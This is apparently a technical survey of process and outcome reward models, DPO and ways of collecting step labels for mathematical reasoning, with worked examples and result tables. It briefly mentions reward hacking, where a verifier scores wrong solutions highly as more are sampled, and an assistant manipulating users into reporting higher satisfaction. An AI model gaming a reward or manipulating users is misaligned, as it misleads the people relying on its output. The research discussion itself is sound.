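# Process reward models and stepwise preference learning for reasoning chains, and how they hold up under noisy labels

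## Reasoning steps, rewards and preference models

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a language model's written reasoning. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score and is trained on whether final answers are correct. Both came out of work on mathematics problems, where writing out the steps helps a great deal. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of problems when trained to write out its steps, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone. But the steps have to be checked, which takes far more work than comparing the final answer with an answer key.

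Researchers use the scores to choose among finished solutions, to guide the model as it writes a solution, and to provide the reward in further training. A related family of methods needs only judgments about which of two solutions, or two possible next steps, is better.

### A reasoning chain

The running example is a small algebra problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which used it to show the screen where people graded a model's steps. A fraction's denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator?

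1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. Expanding gives 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = 14.

The answer is correct, since 14/35 is 2/5. These six lines are a reasoning chain, the sequence of written steps between a problem and its final answer. A prefix is the problem together with the steps written so far. The policy is the language model that writes the steps, and it gives a probability to each possible next step from a given prefix.

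If the policy mistakenly multiplies only the first term in the bracket by 2 at step 5, it writes 5x = 6x − 7, and step 6 follows correctly with x = 7. A third chain, also invented for illustration, makes the same error at step 5, then a second error at step 6 that happens to cancel the first, and ends on x = 14.

The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. Most work splits the text at line breaks, but models differ considerably in how often they use them. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected solutions from twelve models and used another model to re-divide every solution so that each paragraph held one complete piece of reasoning.

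### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

The two kinds of reward model learn from different labels, and the three chains show where the labels part.

| Chain | Step 5 | Step 6 | Outcome label | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5x = 6x − 14 | x = 14 | correct | all correct |
| Faulty | 5x = 6x − 7 | x = 7 | incorrect | first error at step 5 |
| Lucky | 5x = 6x − 7 | x = 14 | correct | first error at step 5 |

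The training itself is ordinary classification. If the label y is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the model outputs a score r between 0 and 1, the loss is

−[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ].

With cross-entropy loss, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 when the label is "correct" and 2.3 when it is "incorrect". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses one such loss term per solution for an outcome reward model (ORM) and adds up one term per step for a process reward model (PRM).

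An outcome reward model (ORM) can also score each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained both an ORM and a process reward model (PRM) to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. The ORM's target at each step was whether the whole sample ended on the right answer, while the PRM's was whether the steps so far were right. A model is therefore an ORM if its labels come from final answers. At test time, people usually use only the ORM's last prediction as the score for the solution.

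Outcome labels miss the errors in a chain that reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, and such chains are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had mathematicians check solutions whose final answers were correct. They found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of these on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The shares were 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The annotators counted a missing justification as an error, so some of these solutions are incomplete rather than false. The solutions came from open models of 2024 or earlier, with at most 72 billion parameters, so the percentages should not be read as rates for current frontier systems. The rise with difficulty is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves, since it held for every model in the sample.

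Step labels were expensive from the start because, although a program can check the final answers in MATH, Lightman and colleagues had to pay people to judge the steps. Those judgments became the PRM800K dataset. They thought the labels were worth the money partly because a step label locates the error. It also makes credit assignment easier, which means working out which decisions led to a good or bad result. On a hard problem, nearly every sampled solution contains an error, so the label "incorrect" carries little information, and an ORM has to infer that, for example, step 5 was wrong and steps 1 to 4 were fine.

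The remaining reason is that step feedback rewards reasoning that a person has reviewed and endorsed, whereas rewarding only answers does not discourage chains that reach the right answer by luck. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of teaching, where a right answer with a muddled explanation may confuse a student more than it helps. A wrong derivation of a right answer is also harder to filter out before the student sees it than a wrong answer is. They therefore reported a separate trace error rate, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one incorrect step.

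### Values, votes and best-of-N

A rollout is a continuation that the policy samples from a prefix all the way to a final answer. Rollouts can be used to estimate the value of a prefix, the probability that the policy will reach the right answer from there. Suppose ten rollouts from the end of step 4 reach the correct answer, 14, eight times. The estimated value is then 0.8. Ten rollouts from the faulty step 5 might reach 14 only once, in a rollout that corrects the error, and the estimate drops to 0.1. Rollout labels use such drops to locate bad steps without anyone having to read them.

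Value depends on the policy as well as the prefix, because a stronger model recovers from more mistakes. Value also differs from correctness, since rewriting 2/5 as 4/10 after step 3 would be valid but would bring the solution no closer.

The first verifier for GSM8K, built by Cobbe and colleagues, was a value estimator of this kind. They labelled 100 sampled solutions per problem by final answer alone and trained the verifier to predict success after every token (a word or fragment of a word). It learned more slowly than a version that judged only the finished text, but ended up better. They guessed that predicting at every token pushed the verifier to assess the reasoning instead of memorising answers.

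The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual alternative, majority voting, needs no reward model and picks the most common final answer. Suppose five chains for the fraction problem end in 7, 7, 7, 14 and 14, and a reward model scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7. Majority voting returns 7 and best-of-N returns 14. A hybrid adds up the scores for each answer and picks the highest total, which here is 14, with 1.6 against 0.4 for 7. Uesato and colleagues found that the hybrid did slightly better than best-of-N. Majority voting and the hybrid both need final answers that a program can match, so neither works for proofs.

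A PRM scores every step, so best-of-N has to combine these scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Four steps at 0.98 and one at 0.05 give about 0.05, so one bad step is enough to give the whole chain a low score. The product also penalises length, since five steps at 0.98 give 0.90 and twenty give 0.67. Taking the lowest step score avoids this length penalty, but the product did better in their tests.

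When Cobbe and colleagues selected solutions using scores from their 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. Sampling more solutions makes it more likely that one of them is wrong in a way that the verifier scores highly. This is an early and mild case of reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it should measure does not.

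### ProcessBench and the problem sets

Many papers judge a PRM by its best-of-N accuracy. That number also depends on the quality of the model that wrote the solutions, and it counts a solution as a success even if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test error-finding directly, using 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the model under test must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none.

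Only the earliest error counts, because the steps after it are hard to grade. In the faulty chain, "x = 7" is the wrong answer, but it follows correctly from the line above. At least three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked every solution, and the organisers brought in a fourth and a fifth where the first three disagreed. They discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, and about 30% of the material in all. This presumably made the remaining labels cleaner but removed some of the hardest cases.

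A PRM gives each step a score, so its users have to set a threshold for calling a step wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which reports ProcessBench results, treats the first step scored below 0.5 as the error and counts the chain as correct if no step scores below 0.5.

Two accuracies result: the share of flawed chains in which the model finds the right step, and the share of correct chains that it passes. ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean. On the GSM8K portion, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, an open PRM trained on rollout labels, scored 32.4% on flawed chains and 91.7% on correct ones:

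F1 = 2 × 32.4 × 91.7 / (32.4 + 91.7) = 47.9.

An ordinary average would have been 62, which overstates the performance of a model that misses two errors in three. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model that approves every chain scores zero, and one that rejects most correct chains also scores low. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model that the organisers only prompted to look for mistakes, found 44.4% of the errors but passed just 6.2% of the correct chains, for an F1 of 10.9.

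Most comparisons between outcome and step supervision use GSM8K or MATH. GSM8K has 8,500 problems, each needing two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. MATH has 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*. Papers often test only on MATH-500, the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues held out from their training data.

GSM8K and MATH-500 no longer separate frontier models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the gaps between them are no larger than measurement noise. The top five MATH-500 scores they collected range from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives 0.92 on a saturation index with a maximum of 1. Vals AI, which runs the models itself for its *MATH 500* leaderboard (2026), no longer adds new ones; the final top three scores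 were 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates GSM8K as a legacy benchmark with almost no diagnostic use for frontier systems. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MATH-500 score in the reports for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it notes that developers may omit a score for reasons other than saturation.

The sets are still useful for comparing training methods on small models, even though the top models have saturated them. Llama 3.1 8B, typical of the open models in this literature, solved 44.4% of the problems on the Vals AI board, which leaves plenty of room for one method to beat another. But a five-point gain at that level is weak evidence of how the same method would affect a model that already solves nearly all the problems.

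### From preferences to a reward

Comparisons are often easier to collect than good worked examples, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. A preference pair consists of two alternatives for the same prompt, a and b, with a label saying that a is better. To get from such pairs to a numerical reward, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce preferences. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

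P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(a) − r(b) is the margin. When the margin is 0, a and b are equally likely to win, and when it is 2, a wins 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change these probabilities.

Fitting a reward model then means choosing r so that the recorded preferences come out as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising

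−E[ log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) ],

where x is the prompt and E is the average over all pairs in the data. With a margin of 2 in the right direction a pair costs 0.13; with the same margin in the wrong direction it costs 2.13. The same loss can train a PRM if a and b are alternative steps or partial solutions, as Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, set out.

The traditional next stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy π so that it produces high-reward text. Left to itself this drifts toward whatever the reward model overrates, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

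maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here the policy π generates the response y, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A larger β penalizes departures from the reference more heavily.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, define

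π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt) for a given prompt. The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the solution.

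On its own this is of little practical help, because nobody can compute a sum over every possible text. But β log Z(x) is the same for both members of a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the preference probability that contains policies and no reward. Replacing π_opt with the policy being trained, π_θ, and asking as before that the recorded preferences be as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

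L = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π_θ(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)) ) ].

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the reward. This quantity, called the implicit reward, is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model and negative when less likely.

DPO measures a response's implicit reward relative to a reference policy, π_ref. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters the DPO loss only through π_ref, with no separate penalty term. Ideally, π_ref is the model that generated the preference pairs. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the preferred responses.

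β works as an exchange rate between reward and change in probability. To reach a margin of 2 with β = 1, training must shift the odds of a against b by a factor of e², about 7, relative to the reference. With β = 0.1 the same margin takes a factor of e²⁰, nearly 500 million. A small β therefore lets the data pull the policy a long way from where it began, and a large β keeps it close.

The algebra also holds when a and b are single steps rather than complete responses. If x is the prefix ending at step 4, a can be "5x = 6x − 14" and b "5x = 6x − 7", and the loss will train the policy to prefer one next step to the other. The original experiments did not include this case; they covered sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

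Each gradient step on the loss raises the probability of a and lowers that of b, with each pair weighted by σ(implicit reward of b − implicit reward of a). At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight falls to 0.05 once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 3, and rises to 0.95 if it ranks the pair wrongly by 3. This concentrates training on the policy's mistakes, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. However, the weight is just as high when the policy is right and the label is flipped, meaning the pair was recorded the wrong way round.

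## Step labels given by people

### Outcome and process supervision on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on a natural-language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. They varied the supervision used to train both the policy and the reward model used to choose among the policy's solutions.

The outcome-based policy started from a prompt with five worked examples and then learned only from final answers. In each cycle, it generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer. The process-based policy learned to imitate the full written solutions in GSM8K. Imitation needs hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem, while filtering by final answer needs one to four.

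The PRM needed step labels from people, who saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution. They marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that someone would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

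| Policy training | Selection among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer filtering | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Answer filtering | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

The trace-error figures come from two people's ratings of 200 solutions per model that reached the right answer. The low end of each range counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found an error, and the high end counts it if either did.

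The two ways of training the policy gave nearly the same final-answer error, but with answer filtering, far more of the correct answers had faulty reasoning. In one problem about face masks, the model trained with answer filtering reached the correct total of 12 after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

The choice of reward model made much less difference. With the imitation policy, the PRM beat the ORM by less than a point on both measures, and the trace-error ranges overlap almost completely. The ORM was trained without step labels, yet selecting with it cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the kind of final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model learns to recognise a sound step more easily than it learns to work out the answer internally. Training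 the five-example policy on solutions that the ORM scored highly, instead of on all solutions with the right answer, also cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

They warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, a bad step can improve the measured outcome, such as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting higher satisfaction.

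The ORM also had far more training data than the PRM. It was trained on 96 solutions per training problem, roughly 680,000 in all, while the PRM was trained on 1,560. Because that set was so small, the PRM started from the ORM's weights. The near-tie therefore doesn't show which kind of label is better when both are plentiful.

### How PRM800K was made

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more step labels and moved to the harder MATH problems. Their large models all started from the base version of GPT-4, before any training on human feedback. One fixed model wrote all the solutions, so the experiments test only the reward models.

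Labellers gave each step one of three labels:

- Positive: the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it makes progress.
- Neutral: the step meets the same standard but makes no progress.
- Negative: anything else, which includes steps that are merely unreasonable or hard to check.

In the fraction problem, rewriting 2/5 as 4/10 would be neutral. The researchers also used the neutral label for ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading step, so that they could decide later how to count them. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), a later paper that reuses the data, defines neutral steps more narrowly, as free of error but not optimal.

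Labelling stopped at the first negative step. In the faulty chain, steps 1 to 4 would get positive labels, step 5 a negative one, and step 6 none. (Under the DeepMind rule, step 6 would count as incorrect.) Stopping there kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of supervision indicate whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one. Labels beyond that point would have given step supervision a larger advantage. Stopping also limited the work of labelling. Without an answer key, a person can only judge a solution by looking for its first mistake, so recording where it is takes almost no extra work.

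An early phase produced about 5% of the data. In it, labellers judged several alternative next steps at every point and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow because the alternatives were repetitive and some solutions had long runs of neutral steps. The researchers then switched to complete solutions, collected in ten rounds. The final training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

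In each of the ten rounds, they sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with the best PRM so far, and gave human labellers mainly the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, which they called "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. If the PRM gives the faulty chain a high score although it ends on x = 7, it must have scored at least one step wrongly, and human labels will show which. A solution with an obvious blunder already has a low score, so the PRM learns little from labels on it.

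With this selection, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions in PRM800K end on the right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. The dataset therefore probably contains few solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, the one case that answer checking cannot catch.

Lightman and colleagues trained the PRM to predict each step's label as a single token after the step's last token. This is ordinary next-token prediction, so it needs no change to the model, and one pass over a finished solution scores every step.

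### The large comparison and its confounds

The test was best-of-N on the 500 held-out MATH problems, with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. With 1,860 solutions, Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM's choices were right on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead over the ORM, 29 problems out of 500, widened as the number of samples grew, and the PRM led at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more samples, much as the first GSM8K verifier had, while the PRM held steady.

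The PRM also failed on some problems. In one, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counted five ways to return the same colour, one per colour, and missed that Bob now has two balls of that colour to choose from. The PRM accepted this step, which looks reasonable on its own but leads to an answer of 1/6, half the true value.

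Lightman and colleagues also tested both reward models on AP and AMC exam questions released after they had compiled the pretraining data, so the models could not have memorised them. Each method chose among 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
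| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its overall lead over voting comes from the AMC questions. Each exam had only 45 to 84 questions, so the individual scores are rough, and the PRM's lead over the ORM on the AMC is only three or four questions.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The PRM was trained on the 75,000 solutions that people labelled, which were chosen to be convincing and mostly wrong. The ORM was trained on 100 unselected solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large that did not overlap with the PRM's. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would have been unfair to it, since nearly all of them would have been labelled "incorrect".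 A second confound is that checking only final answers gives a positive label to chains that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which harms the ORM for a reason unrelated to how detailed the feedback is.

### A large PRM as the labeller

Rerunning the comparison with people would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues let the large PRM stand in for them. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model, which had used roughly 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4, and trained three series of small reward models on identical solutions:

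- a PRM, with step labels from the large PRM up to the first error;
- an ORM that learned to call a solution correct only if the large PRM accepted every step;
- an ORM with labels from checking the final answer.

Because the large PRM was slightly biased towards labelling steps as correct, a step counted as wrong whenever the model gave the negative label a probability above 20%.

The first two series use the same judgments from the large PRM and differ only in whether the small model learns where the error is or merely that there is one. The small PRM clearly outperformed the ORM at every dataset size, which is the best evidence in the paper that the location of the error matters. The ORM trained on labels from the large PRM also beat the one trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to chains that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the large PRM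 can reject but a check of the final answer would accept.

The same curves could reconcile the two studies. A small number of step-labelled solutions performed about as well as a large number of outcome-labelled ones, roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. With equal numbers, step labels were better even when the only measure was the final answer. However, a single model probably labels more consistently than a group of people, so the experiment may overstate what the same number of human labels would achieve.

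The researchers also used the small-scale setting to test active learning, which means choosing which examples to label. They trained a small selector model on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions they picked for labelling, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. From the slopes of the fitted lines, they estimated that this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling at random. The advantage seemed to shrink at 200 solutions per problem, where they were picking a fifth of the pool and could no longer be very selective.

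The 2.6 figure comes from the small study, which kept its selecting PRM fixed. In the human labelling effort, the team retrained the selecting PRM after every round. When they tried retraining the selector in the small study, the process became unstable for reasons they could not find, and the resulting models were no better.

### From step scores to a solution score

The product and the minimum of the step scores can rank two solutions in opposite orders. For example, a chain of five steps that each score 0.95 ranks above a chain of ten steps that each score 0.96 by product, but below it by minimum.

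| Chain | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps at 0.95 | 0.95⁵ = 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 steps at 0.96 | 0.96¹⁰ = 0.66 | 0.96 |

The product picks the short chain and the minimum picks the long one.

The case for the product follows from where labelling stops. Since people labelled nothing after the first error, the PRM learned to judge each step only where all the earlier ones were sound. Its score for step t therefore estimates the probability that step t is correct given that steps 1 to t − 1 are, and multiplying such conditional probabilities gives the probability that the whole chain is correct:

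P(all n steps correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Each DeepMind label covers all the steps so far, so the last score alone estimates whether the whole chain is correct. Multiplying the scores would count an early error again at every later step.

On this reading, it is reasonable for longer chains to get lower products as long as the scores are accurate, because ten steps give more chances to go wrong than five. Splitting a step that scores 0.95 into two smaller ones at about 0.975 leaves the product unchanged. The same split can raise the minimum, so a model could get a better minimum just by writing shorter steps. But the product is more sensitive to scores that are all slightly too high. If ten steps should each score 0.96 but get 0.98, the product rises from 0.66 to 0.82, while the minimum rises by only 0.02.

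Lightman and colleagues got similar results whether they scored a solution by the product of its step scores or by the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as positive, the product solved 78.2% of the problems and the minimum 77.6%. When they counted them as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The highest and lowest of these results differ by only four problems out of 500. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, preferred the minimum to both the average and the last step's score when ranking answers to college-level questions in 14 subjects, but they did not test the product. The minimum can also be used to turn step scores into a training reward for reinforcement learning.

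### Disagreement and error in human labels

Uesato and colleagues screened candidate labellers with solutions on which three of the researchers agreed about the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three out of four right, and 21 of 91 passed. The team later discarded the labels from four of the 21, about a fifth of the training labels, because those four agreed with other labellers less than 75% of the time.

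Among the labelers who remained, two people marking the same training solution agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. This figure slightly overstates agreement, because the same duplicate ratings were used to decide whom to remove. Most of these solutions were also easier to label because they had wrong answers, and such solutions often contain one clear mistake.

Agreement was much weaker on solutions with right answers. Raters agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole trace was correct, but most of these traces were correct, and two people who approved nearly everything would also agree often. Cohen's κ corrects for such chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here κ was only 0.34, which implies chance agreement of about 80%.

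The ranges in the first table show the same problem. For the imitation policy with ORM selection, at least one rater found an error in 8.3% of the solutions, but both found one in only 0.6%. Some objections were trivial. One rater failed a solution because of a blank line before the answer. The fall in trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% is probably real, but the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is too small to interpret.

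For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues admitted labellers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers slipped more test questions into the later work and removed labellers whose quality dropped too far. Labellers saw the correct final answer, which could clear up their misunderstandings, but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. The paper does not report a rate of agreement between labellers for the finished dataset.

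Zeng and colleagues estimate the accuracy of PRM800K at around 80%, but they cite only a GitHub discussion thread, so the figure is a rough guess. Even so, human step labels are still the usual standard for judging automatic labels.

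## Step labels made by rollouts, model judges and proof checkers

People judged about 800,000 steps for PRM800K. To avoid that expense, researchers have tried getting step labels from the answer key, another language model's judgment, and software that checks proofs.

### Rollout labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, produced step labels from nothing more than an answer key. They count a step as good if a model can still reach the right answer from it. To test this, a model that they call the completer samples N rollouts from the prefix ending with that step, and a program compares the final answers with the correct one. The label takes one of two forms:

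hard label = 1 if any of the N rollouts reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

soft label = (number of rollouts that reach the correct answer) / N

The correct answer to the fraction problem is 14. Suppose N is 8, and six of the eight rollouts from the end of step 4 reach 14 while the other two make slips. Step 4 gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. Step 5, "5x = 6x − 7", is faulty. Suppose seven rollouts from it carry on to x = 7 and one corrects the mistake and reaches 14. Step 5 gets a soft label of 0.125, but its hard label is still 1, because the hard label is 0 only if all eight rollouts miss 14.

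A faulty step's hard label therefore depends on the number of rollouts, N. If each rollout reaches the right answer with probability v, the chance of a hard label of 1 is 1 − (1 − v)^N. With v = 0.1, that is 34% for four rollouts, 57% for eight and 99.9% for 64. When Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand, hard labels agreed with their marks 86% of the time with four rollouts and less often with more. Soft labels moved closer to the human marks as N grew. Verifiers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, and the researchers chose hard labels because they are simpler to train on. The PRM only has to predict one of two special tokens after each step.

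The solutions in the dataset came from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K and MATH. Each model generated 15 solutions per problem, and removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer, an open mathematics model called LLemma-7B, generated eight rollouts per step. If each solution had six steps, that would be about 21 million rollouts.

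The method needs a program that can check the final answer and a completer that can solve the problem. If the completer fails even from a flawless prefix, every step gets a 0. Larger completers gave better labels, as did completers already trained on the questions they were labelling. When Wang and colleagues removed those questions from the training data, the labels got markedly worse. Rollout labels are therefore probably weakest on problems the completer can barely solve. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that rollout estimates can be too pessimistic, causing a search guided by them to abandon sound lines of reasoning.

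### Math-Shepherd against an ORM and majority voting

Wang and colleagues tested the resulting PRM by choosing among 256 solutions per problem, scoring each solution by its lowest step. These are the accuracies on MATH-500 for three models that wrote the solutions:

| Solutions from | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Voting weighted by ORM | Voting weighted by PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
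| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

The PRM beat the ORM and majority voting each time, but with DeepSeek-67B its lead was only eight or nine problems out of 500. With that model, weighted voting with the ORM did as well as the PRM alone. On GSM8K, the PRM led the ORM by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K solutions are short enough that an ORM doesn't need step labels, which would fit the near-tie that Uesato and colleagues found on the same problems.

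Both reward models were trained on the same pool of solutions, so this comparison avoids the main confound in the large PRM800K experiment. But the PRM's labels took eight rollouts per step, while the ORM's took one answer check per solution, so the ORM could have had far more solutions for the same computing budget. It's unclear whether that would have closed the PRM's lead, which was about 4 points with 10,000 training solutions. From the shape of the curves, Wang and colleagues thought that the PRM also had the higher ceiling.

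On MATH, training on the automatic labels even gave better results than training on PRM800K's human labels. This doesn't show that rollouts label a given step better than people do, because the automatic dataset was about four times as large. Also, GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while the solutions under test came from open models with a different style.

A 70-billion-parameter PRM chose better solutions as the number of candidates grew, while a 7-billion-parameter PRM chose worse ones. When the smaller PRM chose among solutions generated by the 70-billion-parameter model, its choices were worse than those made by majority voting.

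### Binary search for the first error

Most of those rollouts are unnecessary if the goal is only to find the first error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which finds that error by binary search. The algorithm samples rollouts from the midpoint of a solution with a wrong answer. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, it repeats the process on the second half of the solution. Otherwise, it repeats the process on the first half.

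Suppose a solution has 16 steps and the first error is at step 7.

1. All rollouts from step 8 fail, so the error is in steps 1 to 8.
2. Some rollouts from step 4 succeed, so it is in steps 5 to 8.
3. Some from step 6 succeed, so it is step 7 or 8.
4. All from step 7 fail, so it is step 7.

With eight rollouts a round, this takes 32 rollouts, while testing every step takes 128. The saving grows with the length of the chain, because doubling the number of steps adds only one round.

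The search relies on the assumption that once all rollouts from one prefix fail, all rollouts from longer prefixes will fail too. A model that sometimes corrects its own errors breaks this assumption. If step 7 is wrong and each of eight rollouts from step 8 has a 10% chance of recovering, there is a 57% chance that at least one succeeds. The search then moves to steps 9 to 16, never returns to step 7, and labels it correct. On hard problems, the search can make the opposite mistake. If a sound prefix leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in 66% of cases, and the search marks too early a step as the first error. Testing every step would at least reveal an inconsistent pattern, such as a failure followed by a success.

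OmegaPRM also saves computation by storing its rollouts in a tree. Each node is a problem with the steps so far, and each branch is a possible next step, so a rollout sampled to test one solution can later be searched for errors itself. ModalMinds' *MM-PRM*, an open implementation that starts from about 10,000 school mathematics problems, repeatedly selects a stored rollout, searches it for the first error, and updates the success estimates in the tree. The selection favours rollouts that went wrong from a prefix with a high estimated chance of success.

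Another way to run fewer rollouts is to train a model to predict how often they would succeed. The survey of reward modelling describes one such estimator, SORM, which learns entirely from synthetic data and gives less pessimistic scores.

### Model judges

Researchers give a model judge the problem and the solution, and prompt it to identify the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. They label the identified step "incorrect" and the steps before it "correct". This can take as little as one query per solution. It also needs no answer key, so it works for proofs and for subjects where a program cannot compare answers. Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model to label most of the data for their 14-subject PRM, and checked a small part of it by hand.

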